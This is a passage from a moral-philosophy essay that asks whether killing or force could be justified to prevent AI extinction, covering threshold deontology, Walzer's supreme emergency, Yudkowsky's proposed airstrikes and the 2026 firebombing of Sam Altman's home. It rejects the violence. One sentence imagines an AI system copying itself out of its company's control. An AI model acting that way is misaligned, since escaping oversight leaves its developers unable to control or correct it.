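The last row of the table matters most for AI. In this case, an act is certain to kill one innocent person and has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion. The expected number of lives saved is 8,000, eight times the threshold. On the expected-lives reading, the killing is permissible, and it may be required if crossing the threshold creates a duty. On the likely-rescue reading, it is wrong for any cut-off *c* above one in a million, and nobody would set *c* lower than that for a killing.

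The example so far assumes that the act can only help. Suppose it also has a two-in-a-million chance of *causing* the catastrophe, perhaps because a killing would discredit the people persuading governments to act. The act now raises the overall risk by one in a million, for an expected loss of 8,000 lives in addition to the victim's. A change in probability too small for anyone to measure has turned a supposed duty into a grave wrong.

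To reach the threshold of 1,000 lives, the chance that the killing averts the catastrophe must exceed the chance that it causes one by at least one in eight million. Nobody can estimate the effects of a political killing that precisely, yet even an error that small can change whether the killing is permissible.

Philosophers call this kind of ignorance cluelessness, and Greaves distinguishes two varieties. In simple cases, your evidence is the same for each option. You have no idea whether picking up a pen with your left hand instead of your right will lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years, but you have the same evidence for both hands, so you can reasonably ignore typhoons. In harder cases, such as an attack on an AI company, there is different evidence on each side and no clear way to weigh it. The attack might delay a dangerous system, but it might also make the company more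 secretive or governments less willing to listen. The evidence for these effects is of different kinds, and there is no reason to think the effects cancel out.

We can represent this with a range instead of a single number. An honest estimate of the act's result might run from 8,000 lives saved to 8,000 lives lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views about what to do then. On one, you may choose an option if it comes out best on at least one estimate in the range, which would permit nearly everything. On another, there is no fact about what you ought to do. Neither view is a good guide to whether to kill someone. The burden of justification falls on the person who wants to override a constraint, and she hasn't met it if her own estimate leaves open that she will make things worse. When the range includes serious harm, it seems right to leave the constraint in place.

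### Many people and many acts

The expected-lives reading would be worrying even if people could estimate *q* precisely. A threshold of 1,000 lives requires an act to reduce the risk by only one in eight million, and a great many people could carry out a great many acts that do so.

Suppose that 100,000 people each kill someone, and that each killing reduces the risk of extinction by one in eight million. Each killing is permissible on this reading. Together they reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 8.75%. The expected number of lives saved is 100 million, which meets the threshold of 1,000 for each victim. But hardly anyone who accepted a threshold of 1,000 lives thought it would permit a massacre that left most of the danger in place. They were thinking of cases like a bomb that will go off unless somebody acts.

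The reading would permit two people with opposite beliefs to kill, each on the evidence as they see it. One thinks that killing a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. The other thinks that advanced AI is humanity's best protection against a pandemic that would kill everyone, and that killing a campaigner for a pause has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. Each calculates that the killing would save 8,000 lives in expectation, though at most one of them can be right about whether AI raises or lowers the risk.

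Decision theorists use the word *fanaticism* for the view that any chance of a good result, however small, can outweigh a certain good if the result is large enough. A person who maximises the expected number of lives saved is a fanatic in this sense, since there is no upper limit to how many lives could be at stake. Fanaticism has serious arguments in its favour, so this might not be enough to dismiss the expected-lives reading. Suppose you can either save one person, chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving all of them and leaving them slightly healthier as well. Each person has the same chance of survival either way, so the added health benefit gives everyone reason to prefer the long shot. It therefore seems that you should choose it, although you will almost certainly save no one.

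That argument works because the gamble is better for everybody. It doesn't support killing someone for a slim chance of saving humanity, because that gamble is much worse for the victim, who is certain to die. Everyone else's chance of survival rises by one in a million. People give up that much safety for small conveniences, such as cycling to a shop instead of walking. Some contractualists think we should judge risky acts by what each person stands to gain or lose beforehand. On their view, the victim's objection to being killed is far stronger than anyone else's objection to losing such a small benefit. Other contractualists look at how things turn out, and if everybody dies, everybody has lost as much as the victim. Even on this view, it is not obvious that such a remote possibility justifies imposing a certain loss on the victim.

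### What a defender of expected lives can answer

Defenders of the expected-lives reading can point out that an honest calculation also counts an act's bad effects, and that most violent acts would then fail the test. This is probably true, but it makes the ban on killing depend on a forecast. A person who sincerely forecasts a net one-in-eight-million chance of averting catastrophe would have permission to kill.

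They can also say that an act must be compared with its alternatives. If a month of lobbying would reduce the risk as much as a killing, the killing adds nothing that could justify it. *q* should therefore be the reduction in risk beyond what the person could achieve without wronging anyone. This sensible requirement rules out many supposed justifications, but it does not stop someone who has convinced herself that lobbying is useless, or who thinks she can both lobby and kill.

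A third answer is to limit how much good results can count. Suppose that no rescue, even of the whole world, can count for more than 10,000 lives against the constraint on killing, and that a killing still counts as much as 1,000 lives. Only an act with at least a 10% chance of success could then be justified. This gives the expected-lives reading its own cut-off, and a killing with a one-in-a-million chance of success falls far below it. But if saving the world counts for no more than saving a large town, a person choosing between two harmless projects might wrongly prefer a slightly better chance of saving the town to a chance of saving the world. The defender could avoid this by applying the limit only when an act would wrong someone, as Lee-Stronach's idea suggests, and this version seems the most promising.

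Finally, defenders can attack the likely-rescue reading, which depends on ignoring small probabilities. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) calls this policy "discounting", and absolutists have used it to escape the problem of risk. But small chances can add up. Suppose there are a million locked rooms, each with an innocent guard whom you would have to kill to get in. One room, nobody knows which, contains the only switch that will stop a machine from killing all eight billion people on Earth. The likely-rescue reading forbids opening any one room, because the chance of success is one in a million. Yet it permits opening all of them, because that is certain to succeed and saves 8,000 people for each guard killed. So on this reading, a million acts that are each wrong are permissible together, which is the two-skier paradox in reverse.

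Whether an act qualifies under the likely-rescue reading also depends on how people describe the outcome. An act might have a 60% chance of preventing a disaster within the next decade, but less than a 1% chance of preventing one in any particular month. If the cut-off is 50%, the act qualifies over the decade but not over any single month.

These difficulties are real, but they matter less for a person acting alone. The million rooms are a reason to judge a coordinated plan as a whole, much as Tenenbaum judges a court system differently from a single trial. A government that was really going to open every room could rely on the combined chance of success. But if someone opens only one room, the other 999,999 killings that might have made hers worthwhile won't happen, so she has to justify killing that guard by what her own act is likely to achieve.

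The cut-off also doesn't have to be the same for every constraint. Many who defend a cut-off for the risk of wrongdoing think it should be stricter for graver wrongs, and the same could hold for the chance of doing good. A campaigner wrongs nobody by writing to her representative about AI, so she needs no minimum chance of success. If she stands on a company's lawn after the owner has asked her to leave, she commits a small wrong that she can largely make up for, and a fairly low chance of helping might be enough. To be justified in killing someone, she would need to be almost as certain of success as the philosophers' examples assume.

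## Force by states: the bombing of German cities and airstrikes on an illegal data centre

Governments can carry out plans large enough to decide whether a catastrophe happens, which a person acting alone hardly ever can, and some have deliberately killed innocent people to prevent one. The case philosophers discuss most is Britain's bombing of German cities in the Second World War, which killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. From early 1942, British bombers aimed at built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the raids could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943.

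### Walzer's two conditions

The American political theorist Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), defends only the early part of this campaign. He thinks the rules of war protect civilians even when killing them would bring victory sooner or save lives overall. But he allows a political community to break the rules in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Churchill. The danger must be both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. An imminent defeat that would cost a country only some territory or pride does not qualify. Even in a supreme emergency, leaders may not attack the innocent if they have another way to win.

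Most claims of necessity fail this test. When German troops entered neutral Belgium in 1914, the German chancellor admitted that this was wrong but told parliament that "necessity knows no law". Walzer replies that the invasion only improved Germany's chances in a war over things like Alsace-Lorraine and its African colonies, and that its survival was not at stake.

Walzer thinks Britain's situation was different for about two years after the fall of France in 1940. A Nazi victory would have been an immeasurable evil, and it looked likely. Bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany, and they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a large city. A 1941 study found that of the planes that attacked their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Walzer imagines having to decide whether to bomb cities when refusing would make Germany's defeat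 much less likely. He describes bombing them as wagering a crime that was certain against an immeasurable evil, and concludes that he would have to make the wager.

Walzer declines to put numbers on the probabilities, but his argument resembles the likely-rescue reading of a threshold more than the expected-lives reading, because it requires the bombing to make a large difference to whether the catastrophe happens. He also doubts that the argument is about counting lives, because large nations would then be entitled to do more than small ones. He appeals instead to the survival and freedom of a community. An individual may not kill a bystander to save himself, and Walzer admits he is not sure he can explain why a community may do more.

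By July 1942, Churchill himself was writing that Russian resistance and America's entry into the war had opened up other ways to win. Walzer thinks this ended any excuse for bombing cities, yet most of the victims died later. He also condemns the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, which its defenders said prevented a much bloodier invasion of Japan. He replies that the United States would have launched that invasion itself, to force an unconditional surrender it did not need, and he thinks it should have tried to negotiate first.

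Even leaders who face a real supreme emergency are, in Walzer's words, "murderers, though in a good cause". He doesn't want courts to punish them, but he thinks they must bear guilt for what they did. Arthur Harris, who commanded the bombers, received no peerage after the war, unlike other well-known commanders. Walzer sees some value in this snub because it showed that Britain was not proud of the bombing. He would have preferred Churchill to tell the country openly about the harm done to secure its survival.

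The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, points out that Walzer's view is paradoxical. Walzer holds that the whole act of bombing was both wrong and the right thing to do, not that it was wrong in one respect and right in another. The philosopher Kai Nielsen thinks this is a confusion, because a leader who chooses the lesser of two evils may *feel* guilty without *being* guilty. A threshold deontologist can avoid the contradiction without going as far as Nielsen, by calling the bombing a permissible lesser evil for which Britain still owed the survivors something.

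### Why only states?

Coady also doubts that the history fits the theory. In the *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he observes that a German invasion became unlikely once British fighter pilots won the Battle of Britain in 1940. The order to aim at city centres came that November, so the emergency may excuse very little of the bombing. Walzer could answer that Germany might have won the war without invading Britain, and that most of Europe was already under Nazi rule. But that answer makes it hard to say when the danger stopped being close. According to a review in Dissent, Coady thinks the whole idea is "too elastic", because so much depends on what leaders regard as an emergency.

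Coady's main objection is that Walzer lets only states use the supreme emergency exception. Bertram (2005), in *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception*, summarises a paper in which Coady defines terrorism as organised violence against non-combatants or their property for political purposes. By that definition, Britain's bombing of German cities was terrorism. Walzer condemns terrorism by militant groups whatever their reasons, and he forgives statesmen, but not militants, for acting under uncertainty.

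Bertram's example is the cleric Yusuf al-Qaradawi, who defended Palestinian suicide bombings on the grounds that Palestinians had no other means of confronting their enemies. Bertram thinks that claim was false. But Churchill defended bombing cities in much the same way, and it is unclear how someone who accepts the argument from Churchill could reject it from a stateless group if the group's factual claims were true. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, raises the related problem of whether our enemies could use the exception too.

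Lund (2011) replies in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* that Walzer's position is consistent with the value he places on political communities. But a community need not have a state. The Jews of the Warsaw ghetto had none, and they faced a supreme emergency if anyone ever has. Coady seems right that being a state can't matter in itself. Bertram concludes that the exception must be available to everyone or to no one, and he and Coady would allow it to no one. Alex Bellamy also rejects the exception in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*.

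Extending the exception to everyone would do little to justify an individual's attack on an AI company. The attacker would still have to show that the catastrophe is close, that nothing else could prevent it, and that the attack would greatly reduce its probability. States meet these conditions more often because they can do more, not because they have special rights.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

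In March 2023, an open letter called for AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in TIME that this was far too little. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower that limit as training methods became more efficient.

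He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a violation of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should put preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers in the alliance should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

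Some people took this as a proposal to use nuclear weapons. Two days later, Yudkowsky explained that he opposed using them first. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He accepted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance threatening a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. But he thought a plan that needed every country's agreement would be impossible. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan either.

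Yudkowsky (2026) restated the proposal in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that April, after a man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. By then, MIRI had published a draft treaty. As Yudkowsky summarises it, the treaty would gather the expensive chips used to train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, where people could use them only under international supervision. Inspectors who found a large cluster outside these centres would not have to work out what it was computing, because the cluster itself would be illegal.

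Yudkowsky's example of enforcement is North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should tell it that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. If North Korea refused, the two countries should carry out the threat. Yudkowsky doubts that it would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would still want the data centre destroyed despite that risk. He wants governments to state the threat plainly in advance so that they never have to carry it out. He argues that wars have often started because one side did not realise what would make the other fight, as when Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990.

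### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky doesn't deny that he is calling for force. He distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, from unlawful force, which they can't. In a well-run country, force comes from a few known sources with rules that people can learn, so anyone who pays her taxes can expect the police to leave her alone. The rules may be very unjust. A peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest is badly treated, but at least he knows how to avoid being hurt. If any citizen might attack anyone whose work he considered dangerous, nobody could know what would keep them safe. (Yudkowsky also argues that individual violence could not stop AI.)

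This explains why calls for a law frighten most people less than calls for street violence. But it doesn't explain what makes force legitimate. A gangster's force is also predictable and avoidable if he tells every shopkeeper the price of protection and never harms anyone who pays. Yudkowsky partly accepted this in 2023, when he wrote that lawful force is not always right and unlawful force is not always wrong. He said one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

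Some states do not meet his standard. In the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader from Russia wrote that its laws are drafted so that everyone breaks them, which lets the government punish whomever it likes. Another reader accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that states always provide it. He argued that when Parliament fought King Charles I in the English Civil War, its force was legitimate because it kept to norms that the king was violating, not because Parliament was already part of the state.

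The reader is right, and his point strengthens Coady's objection to Walzer, but it does little to justify a lone attacker. Parliament was an assembly with procedures, could negotiate, and commanded an army that could obey an order to stop, whereas a man with a firebomb doesn't represent or answer to anyone. The reader also argued that people with no recourse will act in self-defence, and that we should not hope they will refrain. But people who fear AI have some recourse, since in many countries they can vote, campaign and go to court.

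### Would a strike meet Walzer's conditions?

Bombing a data centre differs morally from bombing a city. Cherwell's plan worked by harming civilians, whereas pilots bombing a data centre would aim at machines. If technicians died, their deaths would contribute nothing to the plan, just as the workman's death contributes nothing in the trolley case. The allies could also warn the staff to leave, and if everyone did, the strike would destroy only property.

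A government could make a strike much harder to justify, perhaps deliberately, by building the data centre under a crowded city. The strike might then kill thousands of people who had nothing to do with AI. The allies would not be aiming at these people but would know they were going to die, so the allies would need a justification almost as strong as the one Walzer demands. Afterwards, they would owe the victims' families compensation and an honest account of what they had done.

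Human extinction is grave enough to meet Walzer's first condition. But Walzer could assume that his readers agreed about Nazism, and by the summer of 1940 anyone could see what Hitler's armies had done, whereas the danger from AI is disputed. If rivals like the United States and China signed a treaty giving up a valuable technology out of fear, that would be much better evidence of danger than one person's conviction.

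It is harder to show that the threat is close. A half-built data centre poses no immediate danger, but if the allies waited until it had produced a system that humans could not control, an airstrike might come too late. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can calculate in advance when a system will become that dangerous, and that a laboratory might pass that point without noticing. This uncertainty is a reason to act early, but it also means that the allies could never prove that the danger was close.

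Walzer has a more flexible test for when a state may strike first at an enemy's armed forces. The enemy must clearly intend to do harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel met this test in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops on the border, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and announced that if war came, it would aim to destroy Israel. Egypt probably did not plan to attack immediately, but Israel relied on reservists it could not keep mobilised for long, so waiting weakened it.

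Building an illegal data centre would count as active preparation, and waiting could greatly increase the risk. Intent is harder to establish, because North Korea would be seeking power or wealth, not trying to kill everyone, including its own leaders. Walzer rejects purely preventive wars because they kill people who may have done nothing threatening. He adds that an ordinary arms build-up is not a threat unless it breaks a limit that the countries have formally or tacitly agreed on.

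His test is designed for human enemies, but the owner of a crumbling dam threatens everyone downstream without wishing them harm. If he knows about the cracks, ignores repeated warnings and keeps filling the reservoir, his neighbours seem entitled to open the gates. A government that kept building after the rest of the world had shown it the evidence would be in a similar position. On McMahan's broad account of liability, its leaders would be liable, but the people who live near the data centre would not.

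Bombing one data centre today would leave all the others running. If everyone else were obeying a ban, a single illegal cluster might be the main remaining danger, and destroying it could greatly reduce the probability of catastrophe. This is why Yudkowsky stresses that he means force to protect a ban that is already working. The ban's lack of exceptions also matters. If the United States bombed a foreign data centre while training its own powerful systems, it would face Walzer's objection to Hiroshima, because it would be helping to create the danger it claimed to be averting.

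### Countries that have signed nothing

The strongest objection to calling this law enforcement concerns countries that never joined the ban. Liron Shapira and the AI engineer John Alioto debated it in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026). Shapira, who fears extinction from AI, argued that every serious law includes force as a last resort, and that anyone can avoid it by obeying. Alioto replied that the article in TIME does not limit airstrikes to countries that joined the ban and then broke it. It makes no exception for allies and doesn't require a vote. He also pointed out that people work in data centres, and imagined the United States bombing one in Paris that turned out to be streaming video games.

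Alioto is right about the text, which refers to "a country outside the agreement". Shapira conceded that if only the United States and China signed a treaty and then bombed sites in France or Russia, the treaty would hardly be international. He thought it reasonable to insist that many countries sign first.

Ordinary laws bind people who never agreed to them, so lack of consent does not settle the matter. But the police must normally try to arrest a burglar, and he can dispute the evidence in court before anyone punishes him. An airstrike based on intelligence reports includes neither step, and intelligence can be badly wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. The plain warnings Yudkowsky insists on would notify a government but give it no formal chance to dispute the evidence.

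The United Nations Charter is the closest thing to a law for all countries. Under it, the Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace whether or not the country responsible agrees. The Council could in principle approve a strike on North Korea, but not on Russia, China or the United States, because each of them has a veto.

Yudkowsky cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He thinks that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Historians disagree about this, and some believe the raid pushed Iraq into a larger, secret programme. The raid is also a poor example of law enforcement, because Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

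The allies could bring a strike closer to law enforcement by demanding inspections first, publishing their evidence, and letting a body that includes more than the two strongest countries decide. If a country still refused to stop, they might reasonably say that one government has no right to risk everyone's life. But they would then be claiming to defend the world against a threat, and they would have to prove that the threat was real even if they called the strike treaty enforcement.

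### The risk of nuclear war

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his plan was likely to cause. The strength of this objection depends on the figures.

Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 500 million people. The expected toll is 25 million deaths. To save more lives in expectation than it takes, the strike must reduce the probability of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. Someone who thinks this one data centre has a 10% chance of ending humanity, and that bombing it would remove most of that risk, should accept the gamble. The median superforecaster, who puts the risk of extinction from all AI at 0.38%, would almost certainly refuse.

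A threshold deontologist demands more than a net saving of lives. If an act must save 1,000 lives for each innocent person it kills, a strike with 25 million expected deaths would have to save 25 billion, about three times the number of people alive. On that rule, the strike would be wrong even if it were certain to prevent extinction.

That seems too strict, for two reasons. The allies would share responsibility for the deaths with the government that chose to launch the missiles. And if extinction were otherwise certain, the 500 million people would have died anyway. But the allies still could not ignore these deaths, because they would have foreseen the retaliation, and most of the people it killed would have had no say in the strike or the data centre. The second reason also does not apply when extinction is only a possibility.

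The danger also depends heavily on the target. A country without nuclear weapons could not retaliate with them, and North Korea has far fewer warheads than Russia, which has thousands. Yet Yudkowsky's 2023 clarification uses Russia as its example, and he would have the allies strike even if they were certain that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. To justify that, they would need strong evidence that this particular data centre was likely to produce something nobody could control, not just a general estimate that AI is dangerous.

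## The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home, and attacks on property

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors accuse him of trying to kill Altman and say he wrote warnings of human extinction from AI. Unlike the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposes, the attack had no backing from a government or treaty.

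### Allegations and proof

In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), FBI agent Alexis Villalobos swore that cameras had recorded the attack on the house and a later incident at OpenAI's offices, and that the same man appeared to be in both recordings. Security staff at the offices reported that he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The officers who arrested him found incendiary devices and a three-part document. The complaint does not name Altman, but *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) identifies him as the target.

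According to Villalobos, the document's author says he has killed or tried to kill Altman and must "lead by example" if he is going to urge others to kill. The author also lists names and addresses of people who apparently run, oversee or invest in AI companies. The second part discusses "our impending extinction". The third is a letter telling Altman that if he survives, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the same day.

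*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) announces federal charges against Moreno-Gama of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The firearm is the firebomb, because the federal definition includes incendiary devices. *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (SF District Attorney, 2026) lists state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson. State prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas with a gun, a knife and a list of targets, and that he meant to murder Altman and anyone else in the house. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman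 who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, in case she had helped him.

These are allegations, and Villalobos had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. Rodriguez reported that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to the state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, as calling the case "a property crime at best", since nobody was hurt. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, denied there was any evidence of mental illness. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* quotes her describing Moreno-Gama as someone who "understood what he believed his mission to be".

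The court heard on 8 July that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence was not seeking treatment for now, and that Ward said Moreno-Gama had been in acute psychosis during the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there was enough evidence for a trial. Neither the state nor the federal case had yet gone to trial.

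If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, he may deserve little or no blame, but that would not make the attack right. We can judge the act separately by considering an attacker of sound mind who does what the prosecutors describe because she expects AI to kill everyone.

### Whether an AI developer is liable to be harmed

Absolutists who forbid killing the innocent usually allow killing an attacker in self-defence. The imaginary attacker could therefore argue that Altman is a threat and has lost his right not to be killed. Thomas Aquinas would have rejected this argument, because he thought only public authorities may intentionally kill a wrongdoer. But many other absolutists would have to consider it, and so would threshold deontologists, because a justification based on liability doesn't depend on the stakes reaching a threshold.

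Altman knows that some people think his work could be catastrophic. In 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He also believes that AI will do enormous good and that careful companies should build it. If only blameworthy people are liable, his liability depends largely on whether those beliefs are reasonable. Experts disagree so widely about the danger that a developer can sincerely and reasonably think her work is beneficial, although her salary and reputation give her a motive to think so.

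A developer who privately puts the chance of extinction at 25% and carries on is harder to excuse. She might say that her rivals would build the same systems less carefully. If she is right, she is like a passenger who grabs the wheel of a bus after the driver faints. But she is reckless if she has never seriously checked whether her company reduces the danger. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of developer they are dealing with, and someone who throws a firebomb doesn't give the developer a chance to explain.

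On McMahan's broader account, even a careful driver is liable to defensive harm once her car goes out of control, but if the car had stayed under control, it would have been wrong to harm her to stop it. By the same reasoning, a developer who takes every reasonable precaution becomes liable only if her work really is going to cause a disaster. The two sides dispute whether it will, and an attacker, who can't settle the question beforehand, is herself the unjust threat if she is wrong.

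She could answer that imposing a risk is enough. Someone who points a revolver at a stranger's head and plays Russian roulette is liable to defensive force before anyone knows whether the chamber is loaded. If AI developers are exposing eight billion people to a 10% risk, that seems far worse. This is the best argument for liability, and it shows that sincerity alone does not protect a developer from all interference. But unlike in Russian roulette, nobody knows the odds for AI, and stopping one developer would not remove the danger as knocking the gun away does, because thousands of people at competing companies contribute to whatever danger there is.

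Because so many people contribute to the danger, it is also hard to say where liability stops. The document attributed to Moreno-Gama lists investors as well as executives. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers" and did not mention extinction, and the shooter may have cared only about the local project. But if any contribution to AI made a person liable to lethal force, it would be hard to exclude a councillor who voted for a data centre, or even a customer who pays for a chatbot.

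Liability more plausibly comes in degrees. Suppose a factory owner sincerely believes that her chimney is harmless, but the fumes are making her neighbours ill. They may have the factory closed, since she has no right to profit from poisoning them, but they may not burn down her house. Similarly, a developer who believes in her work could be liable to lose a licence, pay for safety tests or abandon a product if it endangers others. McMahan himself thinks that the less responsible someone is for a threat, the less harm she is liable to suffer, so a developer could be liable to have her project stopped without being liable to be killed.

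### Necessity, proportion and success

A defender must also use the least harmful means that would work. You may not shoot someone who attacks you in an alley if you can step through a door and lock it. The imaginary attacker could campaign, vote, go to court or try to persuade people inside the companies. She may think all of these will fail, and she could be right. But she would also have to show that a firebomb is likely to work better, and the failure of the other methods would not show that.

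The attacker also did not have to decide that night. A person facing a knife has seconds to act, but nothing suggests that the world would have been in more danger if the attacker had waited several hours. The fear that a dangerous system could escape control unnoticed is a reason to take precautions early, but it does not make every early act necessary.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be liable to unnecessary harm. McMahan thinks not, so on his view a needless attack wrongs its victim even if the victim is responsible for a serious threat. On another view, a responsible person may have lost his right against the harm, but inflicting it is still wrong because it serves no purpose. On both views, the attack can be justified only if it is useful.

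Proportionality limits how much harm a defender may do for the good she expects. If a man were about to press a button that would kill everyone, and killing him were the only way to stop him, killing him would clearly be proportionate. Altman has no such button, so the attacker can compare his death with the eight billion deaths of an extinction only by assuming that killing him would prevent it.

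Past events give little reason to assume that killing Altman would stop AI development. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The staff wanted to continue the work, and another company was ready to pay for it. Murder would be different from dismissal, but there is no obvious reason why his colleagues or rivals would stop after it.

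The attacker might reply that people may defend themselves even when they are almost sure to fail. The fighters in the Warsaw ghetto had almost no chance of defeating the German army, and few people think they were wrong to kill soldiers. The philosopher Daniel Statman argues that such resistance can be justified because it defends the victims' honour, even if it can't save their lives. But the ghetto fighters knew who was killing them and knew they had no legal way to stop it. Statman's argument also doesn't justify harming people who are not attackers, and a firebomb thrown at a house endangers several such people.

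### Family, guards and the lesser evil

McMahan applies *narrow* proportionality to harm done to people who are liable to it, and *wide* proportionality to harm done to people who are not. Altman's relatives and neighbours, firefighters, and the guards at OpenAI's offices belong to the second group.

If the attacker doesn't want to hurt these people but knows that she might, she needs a lesser-evil justification for endangering each of them, even if Altman is liable. If she means to kill anyone in the house, as the San Francisco prosecutors allege, their deaths would be part of her plan, and the threshold would be higher still. A guard who knocked her to the ground would not wrong her, since he would be defending innocent people, including himself.

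Even if an attacker is right to accept the highest extinction estimate anyone has offered, her act could either reduce the danger or add to it. Prominent advocates of stopping AI condemned the attack on Altman's home.

Raising the estimate doesn't make the attack better compared with its alternatives either. Suppose a lawful campaign would remove one part in 10,000 of the total risk, and an attack would remove one part in 100,000. The campaign would save ten times as many lives in expectation as the attack, whether the risk is 5% or 95%. A person who becomes more frightened has more reason to do whatever works best, but the same act still works best. These figures are invented, and the attacker may have others, but she needs evidence for them separate from her evidence about AI.

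Frightening other developers into quitting would be a more realistic aim than stopping OpenAI by killing one man, but it would be harder to justify, because the attacker would be using Altman as a means, as the surgeon uses the healthy patient. A threshold deontologist would therefore require a greater benefit and much better evidence that the fear would have the intended effect. A frightened engineer might resign, but her employer could replace her or hire more guards.

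On the evidence available in April 2026, neither a threshold deontologist nor a consequentialist could approve of the attack. The consequentialist needs no special constraint on killing to reject it. She counts the likely deaths, the fear among people who work in AI and the damage to peaceful campaigns, and finds no reliable benefit to set against them.

### Destroying property to defend people

Ward's description of the firebombing as "a property crime at best" depends on treating the gate as the target. Throwing fire at an occupied home in the dark endangers the people inside, no matter what it burns. Attacks on property that are planned to hurt nobody are much easier to defend. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, argues that environmental sabotage can count as defence of oneself or others. On this account, destroying property is justified to the extent that it effectively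 and proportionately protects people from harm. Other moral reasons, such as respect for a democratic decision, could still count against it.

The argument is attractive because an owner's claim to a machine is weaker than other people's claim not to be killed by it. An engineer might see an AI system copying itself out of her company's control and be able to stop it only by wrecking equipment worth millions of dollars. If she did, hardly anyone would blame her, and the owners might well thank her. Even an absolutist about killing could approve, since she would hurt nobody.

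In Montreal in September 2026, vandals attacked the offices of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, and a nearby building belonging to an AI company. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that police suspected a group of about ten people. The police statement mentions only smashed windows and graffiti, despite the word "ransack" in the title. One slogan read "burn the data centers". Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found nearby and released her without conditions. Nobody has established what the vandals believed about extinction.

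Even if they were trying to prevent it, they would have trouble meeting Arridge's first condition. Broken windows don't stop anyone from training an AI system, since researchers can work from home and use computers in another city. Mila was also an odd target, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could end humanity, and some of its researchers work on making AI safer. Wilkins does not name the company in the other building, so it is impossible to judge what threat, if any, its work posed.

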